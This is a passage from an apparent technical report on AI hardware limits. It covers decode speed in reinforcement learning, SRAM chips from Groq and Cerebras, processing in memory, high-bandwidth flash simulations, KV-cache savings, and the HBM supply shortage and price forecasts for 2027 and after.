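These calculations cover training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of how developers improve their models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it knew how to scale up post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

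Writing the answers is decode, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Writing can take most of the chips' time even though it needs only about two FLOP per weight for each token, compared with six for learning from that token. If the chips reach 5% utilization when writing and 40% when learning, writing takes nearly three quarters of their time. The share is higher if the developer discards many of the answers. Faster links between workers do little to speed up this part of the run.

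Long answers also create a latency limit. At 125 tokens per second, a realistic speed for a user sharing a current rack with a hundred others, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 13 minutes. If every update waited for such an answer, a three-month run could make fewer than 10,000 updates, compared with the 2.2 billion batches at the latency wall for ordinary training. With 600 answers per update, the run would cover about 600 billion tokens. A model that uses a trillion weights per token would then need about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a two-thousandth of 10²⁸ FLOP.

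Developers can get past this figure by collecting many more answers per update, or by starting the next update before the slowest answers are finished. The model then learns partly from answers written by a slightly older version of itself, and training becomes less stable if the versions differ too much. Speculative decoding and faster memory shorten the wait directly.

However, reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites. Sites that generate answers need only the latest weights and send back only text. A trillion weights of one byte each would pass through the single switch in Epoch AI's example in under 0.2 seconds. A company could use scattered data centres to generate answers and keep its best-connected cluster for updating the weights, but memory would still limit how fast each site could generate them.

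## Do designs that bring memory closer to the processor deliver?

Memory limits how fast chips can generate text, both for users and for reinforcement learning. Some engineers want to put memory closer to the arithmetic units, and others want to put much more of it beside them. Of these designs, only chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM have shown large gains in products on sale, and those gains are in speed per user. The evidence for the others comes mostly from simulations and engineering estimates. Meanwhile, developers have cut memory traffic by changing the models themselves.

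### Chips that hold the weights in SRAM

The chip companies Groq and Cerebras avoid reloading weights from HBM by spreading a model over enough chips to hold all its weights in SRAM. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX everything we know* compares Groq's arrangement to an assembly line. Software divides the model into stages, and each group of chips stores the weights for one stage and passes only intermediate results to the next group.

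Nvidia now uses Groq's technology in a rack of 256 chips called Groq 3 LPX. By Nvidia's figures, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* lists a Rubin GPU's HBM at 288 gigabytes and 22 terabytes per second. The GPU therefore takes 13 milliseconds to read all of its memory, while the Groq chip takes about 3 microseconds.

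The disadvantage is capacity. A model of 500 gigabytes, the size of Kimi K2.6, would need the following numbers of chips for its weights alone:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 1,000, or about four racks |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 12 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB of HBM | 2 |

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, so twelve of them contain about as much silicon as 680 H100 processors.

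Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient. They note that relying on it was plausible when the two companies started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Nvidia's rack has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory alongside its 128 gigabytes of SRAM, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*. Better manufacturing won't help much, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

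Nvidia divides each layer of the model between two kinds of chip. As daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* explains, Rubin GPUs do the prefill and the attention step, which needs the large KV cache, and Groq chips do the rest of the layer, including the experts. Intermediate results must therefore cross between the GPU and Groq racks twice per layer. If a model has 80 layers and each crossing takes 2 microseconds, the crossings alone limit a user to about 3,100 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

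### Speed per user and total output

The best independent measurement comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system produced 3,400 tokens per second running Google's open model Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). That was about four times as fast as the nearest rival, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. But Gemma has only 31 billion weights, which fit on 62 Groq chips at one byte per weight, so the test doesn't show how fast the system would run a trillion-weight model.

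Cerebras has reported 969 tokens per second for a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, in an announcement listed in the *‘AI hardware’ directory* of gwern.net. Eight B300s would need 6.3 milliseconds per token just to read the model's weights at one byte each, which limits them to 158 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

SRAM chips also need far fewer users to keep their arithmetic units busy. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, each Groq chip does 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is 8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from SRAM, compared with 625 for a B300 reading from HBM. With Llama 3 70B, a batch of about four users is therefore enough for the arithmetic to take as long as the memory reads, compared with about 310 on a B300. However, the model needs 140 Groq chips, while it fits on one B300.

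High speed per user doesn't imply high total output. A full Groq rack does 315,000 trillion operations per second, slightly less than the 360,000 trillion that a GB200 rack does with 8-bit numbers. A company whose users can wait can process thousands of requests together, so it has little reason to prefer the Groq rack. Groq's chips may also be less energy-efficient. More Than Moore reports one analyst's unconfirmed estimate of 600 watts per chip. If that is right, the thousand chips needed for a 500-gigabyte model would draw 600 kilowatts, as much as five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and each chip would do about half as many operations per joule as a B200.

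Yet Nvidia advertises up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models when the Groq rack works alongside Rubin GPUs. A gain that large is possible at very high speeds per user, where GPUs must use small batches that leave most of their arithmetic units idle. It is much less likely for cheap, slow tokens. Nvidia also advertises up to ten times more revenue, but that figure is a projection from estimated prices, which are higher for fast tokens.

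### Owners and customers in late 2026

Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion in December 2025 to license its technology, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. The new rack entered full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as the first announced customer. Samsung makes the chips, which use no HBM.

Cerebras is independent and now publicly traded. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $211 million, up 55% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $142 million, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million. Most of its business is now running models for customers on its own machines. It has partnerships with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, and *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley,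 2026) reported a deal with Microsoft in November.

These customers show that some companies will pay for speed, but Cerebras has not yet shown that it can supply speed cheaply. It lost 67 cents per share in the quarter. Its gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% that analysts expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Part of the shortfall may be due to accounting, because Cerebras deducted $36 million from its revenue for warrants it gave to a customer.

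### Processing in memory and near memory

Another approach moves the arithmetic to the DRAM. Researchers often call all such designs "processing in memory", but Ma and Patterson use that name only when the processor and memory are on the same die, and they use "processing near memory" when the two are on separate dies close together.

Processing in memory puts a small processor beside each of the many banks in a DRAM die, so the data hardly has to move. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing near memory, which puts the processor on a separate die. They still prefer separate dies for data centres, mainly because that design is easier to program. With processing in memory, each piece of the model must fit in one bank, which holds perhaps 32 to 64 megabytes, so a 500-gigabyte model would have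 to be split into 8,000 to 16,000 pieces that rarely need each other's results. With separate dies, each piece can be 16 to 32 gigabytes, so 16 to 32 pieces are enough.

Manufacturing is also a reason to keep memory and logic on separate dies. Factories tune the DRAM process for dense, low-leakage cells, so logic made in it is slow and uses more power. The processors take up room that could hold data, and the die can't get rid of much heat. A special memory die also sells in smaller numbers, so it costs more than a standard part.

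Changes in language models have further weakened the case for putting processors inside DRAM. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashAccel* that newer kinds of attention require more arithmetic per byte of cache, which these processors struggle to provide.

Patel and Singh are more optimistic and call processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, as a complement to other chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and the start-up UPMEM have already built memory of this kind. Ma and Patterson base their doubts partly on their experience with data-centre language models at Google, but their comparison covers bandwidth and power rather than tokens per second. They think processing in memory could still suit phones, which run small models for one user at a time.

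### Memory stacked on logic

Stacking DRAM directly on a processor is one form of processing near memory. Data moves vertically between the dies across the whole area where they face each other, so the length of the processor's edge no longer limits the number of connections.

Ma and Patterson describe two versions. The simpler one adds arithmetic units to the logic die at the bottom of each HBM stack. It keeps the same connections to the DRAM, so bandwidth doesn't change, but the shorter path cuts power by a factor of two to three. An HBM4 stack takes about 40 watts, so a GPU with eight stacks would save at most about 210 watts. This reduces the energy decode uses but doesn't speed it up. The other version also raises bandwidth, by using a new memory interface with more and denser connections. It may require memory makers and chip designers to agree on a standard first.

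Heat, already a problem in HBM, is the main obstacle because a stack has less surface for cooling than the same dies laid side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic for each byte it reads.

Putting logic under the memory works best with few users. If a model uses every weight for each token and stores each weight in one byte, the logic needs about 4 trillion operations per second to keep up with one HBM4 stack when serving a single user. A batch of 100 users takes 400 trillion, nearly two-thirds of the B300's 625 trillion per stack. Operators need large batches to make tokens cheap, but large batches make the logic produce much more heat. Ma and Patterson list how best to arrange the dies as an open research question, and they give no measured speeds for a language model.

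### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) increases capacity instead of bandwidth. The memory company SanDisk proposed it in 2025, and SK Hynix later joined the development. It stacks dies of flash, the memory in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures:

| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
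| Power | Under 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrives | Microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Rewrites before it wears out | Limited | Practically unlimited |

Each read is slow, so HBF gets its bandwidth from doing many reads at once. If a section of a flash die, called a plane, delivers 4 kilobytes every 2 microseconds, 512 planes together deliver about 1 terabyte per second. The chip must request data early enough for it to arrive by the time it is needed.

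The extra capacity is useful mainly for data the model doesn't need for every token. In 50 milliseconds, a common limit on the time per token, an HBF stack can deliver only about 80 of its 512 gigabytes. The rest could hold experts that the current tokens don't use, stored documents or the caches of users who have paused. The extra capacity is much less useful for a model that uses all its weights for every token.

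### Three simulations of flash

Three studies from 2026 simulated language models on GPUs with HBF. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) put only the weights in flash and kept the cache in HBM. Wang and colleagues put both in flash, as did *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026).

| | Oliveira and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Son and colleagues |
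|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware with flash | B200-class GPU with eight HBF stacks added | H200 with six HBF stacks added | Rubin-class GPU with HBF replacing seven or all eight HBM stacks |
| Baseline | Fewest HBM-only GPUs that can hold the weights | Eight H200s | The same GPU with eight HBM4 stacks |
| Text per user | 128,000 tokens | About 11,000 or 21,000 tokens | About 2,000 to 105,000 tokens |
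| Flash read bandwidth per stack | 1 TB/s | 0.77 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Main gain | 2.2x the tokens per second per GPU | 2.5x the tokens per second per GPU, at 100 ms per token | 1.3x to 5.3x as many users per GPU, with eight GPUs |

The gain in the first study comes largely from using fewer GPUs. The baseline spreads each model over four to eight GPUs because the weights don't fit on one. With a single user, those GPUs spend 74% to 85% of their time waiting for each other, mainly because some hold more of the experts that a token needs. One GPU with flash avoids this wait. With 64 users, the work is spread more evenly across the experts, and waiting falls to 22%. Serving 64 users of Llama 3.1 405B within 50 milliseconds per token took 128 GPUs in the simulation, with or without flash, because this model uses all its weights for every token.

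Wang and colleagues got their gain from larger batches. On eight H200s, HBM has room for only 30 users of Llama 3.1 405B with the longer texts. With flash added, the limit becomes time per token rather than memory capacity, and eight GPUs could in theory serve 110 users at 50 milliseconds per token. When flash replaced five of the six HBM stacks, the gain at 100 milliseconds fell from 2.5x to 2x, and at 50 milliseconds two of the four models ran slightly slower than on the baseline.

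The advantage of high-bandwidth flash (HBF) also shrinks as systems grow. In the simulation by Son and colleagues, one GPU with flash could serve models that otherwise needed at least four GPUs. But with 16 GPUs and long texts, HBF raised Llama 4 Maverick's output per GPU by only 4% at 50 milliseconds per token, and by 15% when users could wait a day for an answer. Large operators already have enough GPUs to hold the model, so they would gain less than the headline figures suggest.

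All the studies assume flash that is much faster than existing products. Son and colleagues also tested a stack based on current low-latency flash, which they put at 0.35 terabytes per second. It often supported fewer users than HBM alone, and in one case 95% of the flash capacity went unused. Performance also depends on control software. When Wang and colleagues left out their methods for fetching data early and spreading it evenly over the planes, output fell by 65%, to below that of the HBM-only system.

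Whether flash saves energy depends on the AI model. Oliveira and colleagues assume that reading a bit from flash takes five times as much energy as reading it from HBM. Flash still reduced the energy per token for mixture-of-experts models, because fewer GPUs were idle, but raised it by 64% for Llama 3.1 405B. Wang and colleagues calculated that adding flash would increase a GPU's maximum power by 31% but produce 1.9 times as many tokens per joule.

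### How long the flash would last

Flash cells wear out after about 100,000 rewrites. Wang and colleagues estimate that each GPU would write almost 1 gigabyte of cache per second, or about 149,000 terabytes in five years. At that limit, the GPU's 1,152 gigabytes of flash would last just under four years. They instead assume a limit of a million rewrites, because flash that has to retain data for only a few days can tolerate more wear. Son and colleagues found that three years of use would require more than 100,000 rewrites in most of their cases.

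Flash that holds only the weights still wears out, because reading causes wear indirectly. Each read slightly disturbs neighbouring cells, so the controller has to rewrite a block of flash after about a million reads. In the design by Oliveira and colleagues, a block has 1,024 pages. If generating each token requires reading all of them, and the model produces 50 tokens per second, the block reaches a million reads in 20 seconds. At that rate it uses up 100,000 rewrites in about 23 days.

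Their simulation gave a similar result: 7 to 33 days for the mixture-of-experts models and one year for Llama 3.1 405B. Memory that could withstand a million rewrites would last about ten months on average, and memory that could withstand ten million would last eight years. Memory makers have not published endurance figures for HBF. Smaller blocks and slower output would also extend its life. With the 192-page blocks that Wang and colleagues assume and 10 steps per second, the same calculation gives a lifetime of about 20 months at 100,000 rewrites.

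### Software that reads less memory

Developers can also reduce memory traffic without any new hardware. The largest savings have come from redesigning attention. An attention layer has many "heads", each of which compares tokens in its own way. In the original design, every head stores its own keys and values, the numbers that make up the KV cache. Patel and Singh give a formula for the cache's size:

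bytes = 2 × layers × heads that store data × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, but every group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values, a method called grouped-query attention. Each layer therefore stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, the cache for 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 10.7 gigabytes without sharing. The Llama, Mistral and Gemma families use this method.

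DeepSeek's models go further and compress the cache, as does Kimi K2.6. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, a seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needs, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more weights.

Developers can compress the weights after training. A method called GPTQ reduces them from 16 bits each to three or four with little loss of accuracy, and takes a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion weights. The intermediate results are harder to compress because, in larger models, a few are around a hundred times bigger than the rest. Skipping zeros works well only when the zeros follow a regular pattern, such as two in every four weights.

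Shrinking the cache sevenfold makes almost as much room for users as HBF's tenfold capacity would. It also reduces the data the chip reads for each token, which HBF doesn't. These savings are already widespread, unlike the gains from flash. But developers can't keep halving the number of bits, and they usually have to choose the attention design before they train the model. Longer texts also use up the savings. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found average context lengths had grown fourfold in two years.

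Some of these changes also help the new hardware. Smaller caches mean fewer writes to flash, and storing a trillion weights at four bits each instead of eight cuts the number of Groq chips needed from 2,000 to 1,000.

### Use in training

All the speeds and simulated gains above are for serving. Flash is unsuitable for holding the weights in ordinary training because, at one update every 2.5 seconds, 100,000 rewrites would be used up in three days. SRAM has no such limit, but training stores several extra numbers for each weight, so training in SRAM would need even more chips than serving does.

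Reinforcement learning could benefit more from faster decode. At the speed Cerebras reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a 100,000-token answer takes less than two minutes, compared with 13 minutes at the 125 tokens per second of a busy GPU rack. A three-month run that waits for such an answer before each update could make about 75,000 updates at the Cerebras speed instead of fewer than 10,000. Flash could hold the weights if updates came only at the slower GPU rate, since 10,000 rewrites are a tenth of its rewrite limit. Flash would let each GPU generate more answers at once, but the longest answer would take just as long.

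## How long will memory supply limit the production of AI chips?

The shortage of HBM stacks, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can finish, will very probably last through 2027. The three main makers have already committed most of their output for that year, and new factories take years to build. Forecasts for the following years range from falling memory prices in 2028 to scarcity until 2030. The speed of each stack separately limits how fast one chip can generate text, but increasing it requires better engineering rather than more factories.

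### How the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI tracks the components that the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Their share of the world's HBM jumped in early 2025, and they took almost all of it in the second half of the year.

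The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Its share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, partly because designers put more memory on each chip.

Advanced processors were easier to get, because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. But this slack is shrinking. An analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities saw orders going to Intel and Samsung because TSMC could not fill them all (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*).

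### Why HBM output grows slowly

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They can use the same wafers for HBM or ordinary memory. *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026), from the research firm TechInsights, estimates that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs.

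HBM's lower density explains much of this. SK Hynix's HBM3 needs 1.85 times as much area per bit as the equivalent DDR4. If 99% of the bonds in twelve-die stacks succeed, discarding every stack with a failed bond raises the ratio of area per usable bit to 2.1. A ratio of three would mean only about 62% of otherwise good dies end up in working stacks.

Forecasts in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) imply a ratio slightly below three:

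| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers at year-end | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Wafers per bit, compared with other DRAM | 2.5x | 2.9x | 2.9x |

The scarcity of memory is partly a business decision. Makers can convert existing lines to HBM, but those lines then stop producing ordinary memory, which has become extremely profitable. Buyers and sellers usually set HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter and rose much faster in 2026. TrendForce calculated that from the first quarter, a wafer of DDR5 for server modules earned more than a wafer of HBM. In June, TrendForce relayed a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that SK Hynix was slowing its switch to HBM4 and focusing more on ordinary DRAM. The market-research firm IDC (2026) also names "deliberate supply discipline" as a cause of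 the shortage.

New factories cost $15–20 billion each, by CSIS's figures. They take at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from a Canadian think tank. Several are on the way:

- **Samsung P4.** A new line should reach 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month by the first quarter of 2027, according to Korean reports cited in Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), a blog post.
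- **SK Hynix M15X.** This factory starts at only 10,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*.
- **Micron ID1.** Borecraft expects it in 2027 at the earliest.
- **Samsung P5.** Samsung plans to make this a centre of HBM production, with full operation from 2028, The Asia Business Daily reports.

These additions are small compared with the industry's output. CSIS reports that OpenAI reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 40% of world output, which implies a world total of roughly 2.25 million a month. The new line at P4 would add about 5% to that total, and M15X less than half a percent at its starting rate.

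HBM also needs equipment for drilling and stacking the dies. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports figures TrendForce presented in November. Samsung and SK Hynix together would expand their capacity for this work by 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2027. CoWoS packaging capacity would grow by 83%, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month. Sean concludes that memory will remain a tighter limit than packaging.

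That conclusion depends on the number of dies in each stack. If memory makers switched entirely from twelve dies per stack to eight, 42% more wafers would yield 2.1 times as many stacks. Packaging might then limit production again, though each stack would hold a third less memory.

### Export controls and China's own HBM

China was a major buyer of HBM until the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion. That is about $200 per stack, so these were probably smaller and older than the stacks on current American accelerators. New US export controls then closed off nearly all of the Chinese market. American designers were buying more at the same time, so the lost sales did not leave a surplus.

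Similarly, in late 2026 some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for ordinary server memory, and North American companies quickly took the supply, according to TrendForce figures in 권 (2026), *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*. The controls have changed who gets the memory more than they have relieved the shortage.

The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to make HBM themselves. The leading candidate is CXMT, a DRAM maker that reported sharply higher revenue and set out growth plans for 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). An automated news summary, *Silicon Engineering Digest*, lists CXMT as starting production of 12-layer HBM. This is weak evidence, and even if it were confirmed, we would still know little about how many of the stacks work or how fast they are. Success would help Chinese accelerators first and American designers only indirectly,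 for instance if CXMT's ordinary DRAM let the other makers move more wafers to HBM.

### Where the 121% price rise comes from

Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, reports that the price of HBM4 will rise 121% in 2027, taking a 36-gigabyte stack from about $600 to $1,300. Hart credits the Korea Economic Daily, but the percentage comes from TrendForce and originally described the increase in the average price of all HBM, including older generations, as 박 (2026) reported on 29 September in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Someone seems to have applied it to the price of an HBM4 stack, since $600 plus 121% is $1,326.

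TrendForce revised the increase to 122% in November and gave separate figures for HBM4. Suppliers quote prices per gigabit, and a 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits:

| | Per gigabit | Per 36 GB stack |
|---|---|---|
| All HBM, 2026 average | $1.67 | $480 |
| All HBM, 2027 average | $3.70 | $1,070 |
| HBM4, 2026 | At least $2.05 | At least $590 |
| HBM4, 2027 | $3 to $5.50 | $860 to $1,580 |

Hart's two prices are therefore plausible, even though the percentage is not specific to HBM4. The average also rises because HBM4, which costs more, grows from 31% of shipments to 51%, but at 2026 prices this shift would raise the average by only about 7%. Nearly all of the increase comes from higher prices for the same kind of memory.

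Prices reported from the negotiations are mostly in the upper half of TrendForce's range. 信報財經新聞's *三星新一代HBM4報價 較現行旗艦晶片高逾2倍* cites a Korean report that Samsung was asking for $4.50 to $5 per gigabit, roughly three times the price of the previous generation. The Eugene analyst put Samsung's contracts between about $4 and the high $4 range, and some of SK Hynix's in the low $3 range. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor had heard higher prices for SK Hynix in August: $4 for Nvidia, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD. None of these prices are official.

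Forecasts of HBM prices have a poor record even a year ahead. In September 2025, TrendForce subtitled its report *2026 Global HBM* "HBM3e Price Drop". TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025) explains that buyers had more bargaining power when Nvidia opened talks for 2026, but by December orders for AI chips had risen and so had prices. In July 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought prices could more than double. A month later, analysts quoted in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expected an increase of more than 50%.

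### What the increase adds to a chip

An accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 uses eight 36-gigabyte stacks. If the price of each stack rises from $600 to $1,300, the memory for each chip will cost $10,400 instead of $4,800, an increase of $5,600. Under TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027, the increase could be about $2,200 to $7,900.

That is a lot for one component, but an H100 already sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Companies that pay such prices can afford another $5,600, so the higher price alone probably won't stop many of them from buying chips. But manufacturers can't ship a chip without its HBM, however much buyers offer to pay.

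Memory could still use up a large part of the large cloud companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total spending would grow 50%, but the amount left after memory would fall by about 9%. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's later forecast that shipments of AI chips will grow 54% in 2027. The 68% may be too high, but even a smaller increase in memory's share would leave a smaller part of the budget for processors, buildings and power.

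### Less memory on each chip

Chip designers have begun to plan for less memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, was supposed to use stacks of twelve dies of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia began considering three alternatives in the third quarter: stacks of eight HBM4E dies, twelve HBM4 dies or eight HBM4 dies. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*, by Liu and Liu, also reported that Nvidia might use less memory than planned. As of August, Nvidia had not chosen.

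Nvidia can use fewer dies per stack without making the stack slower, because the number of dies affects only capacity. In June, TrendForce expected Rubin Ultra to have 384 gigabytes per GPU. With eight dies per stack instead of twelve, it would have 256, less than a B300 has today. TrendForce expects speeds of 14 to 16 gigabits per second per wire if HBM4E is ready in time, and 11 to 12 with an improved HBM4.

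The same supply of dies would then fill 50% more stacks. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia preferred the shorter stacks so it could keep shipping about 15 million GPUs, not because it needed less memory. Shorter stacks cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, since each one still needs a base die. They also leave less room for KV caches.

Nvidia has already halved the memory attached to the CPUs in its next Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of low-power DRAM, which is a separate product from HBM. Server makers and cloud companies had also cut ordinary memory in the first half of the year.

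TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027. It expects the number of AI chips to grow by 54%, so the average chip would have about as much memory as in 2026. Total computing power can grow much faster than memory supply. Rubin has as much memory as the B300 but about 2.3 times its advertised speed for training with 4-bit numbers. A supplier that switched entirely from B300s to Rubins and had 55% more HBM could therefore deliver 3.6 times as much computing power for such training.

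The actual increase in 2027 will be smaller, because some of the chips sold in 2026 were already Rubins. Still, an HBM shortage alone does not rule out another year of 2.5x growth in new computing capacity. Memory bandwidth can also grow quickly, since a Rubin has nearly three times the bandwidth of a B300. The shortage mainly limits the number of chips and the total gigabytes of memory, so it hurts long conversations and large models most.

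### When supply might catch up

Most HBM supply for 2027 is already committed to customers. On their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026, Samsung said its HBM for 2027 was sold out, and SK Hynix said it had agreed volumes and prices with its main customers. Micron had agreements for most of its 2027 output, according to Hart. According to Sean's account of Nvidia's filings, the company's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly for memory over several years.

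Forecasts for later years differ partly because they measure different things:

- **Slower price rises.** TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). By the end of the year, they would still be 8–31% higher than at the end of 2026.
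- **Falling prices from 2028.** The investment firm Bernstein expects ordinary DRAM prices to peak within twelve months and then decline gradually, as 권 reported in December. It still expects HBM4 to cost $4 to $5 per gigabit in 2027, about twice as much as in 2026.
- **Balance in late 2028 at the earliest.** Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory-module maker Team Group, gave this date in November, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.
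- **Shortage through 2030.** SK Hynix thinks this is possible, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

IDC expects memory supply to fall short beyond 2027 in key parts of the market, and CSIS reports industry forecasts of shortages until at least 2027.

The two latest dates come from sellers, who gain when customers expect scarcity. A buyer who fears a shortage in 2029 is more willing to sign a long contract at today's prices, and SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about 80% of its revenue, and planned to invest at least 40 trillion won over the whole year. SK Hynix therefore has the money to expand much faster if it believes its own forecast, although factories it started now would not produce much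 before 2029.

That delay makes supply fairly predictable until mid-2028, because any large factory that could add to it by then is already under way. Supply in 2029 and 2030 depends on investments that companies haven't made yet. SK Hynix's 2030 date is possible, but it reflects the company's expectations of demand more than any limit on production.

### Earlier shortages ended in surplus

In past shortages, memory makers earned very high profits, built factories at the same time and then had too much to sell. In early 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle*. Herbst cites Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, CSIS, September 2026) also identifies future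 overcapacity as a risk.

By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite the record profit. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending would slow because of delays in data-centre construction and doubts about returns. Consumers are already buying less, and TrendForce forecasts that shipments of smartphones will fall 7.8% in 2027 and those of laptops 10.6%. If demand for ordinary memory drops far enough, makers can use some of its wafers for HBM instead, provided they have the equipment to stack the chips.

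HBM may be less prone to such swings than ordinary memory. In *The HBM race*, TechInsights argues that the memory market is still cyclical but becoming less so, because most HBM is not an interchangeable commodity. Buyers must approve each supplier's stacks for each chip, and long contracts soften sudden changes. But contracts protect makers only if customers can still pay. Nvidia and Google are also expected to account for about 73% of HBM demand in 2027, so a change of plans at either company could leave a large surplus.

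A memory surplus could also arise in two ways, with opposite effects on AI computing. If new factories catch up with growing demand, chip designers can restore the memory they cut and build more accelerators. If AI companies instead run short of money and cancel orders, memory becomes cheap because growth in computing has already slowed.

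## Have optical links saved power and worked reliably in data centres?

Google's TPU clusters have relied on optical links since 2020, and the links use less than 3% of the clusters' power. Co-packaged optics (CPO) has a much shorter record. In tests it has failed less often than plug-in modules. It cuts the power of each link by about 70%, but the saving for a whole cluster is only 2% to 5%. Companies have so far installed CPO on scale-out links, not on the scale-up links where it could matter most.

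### Google's mirrors

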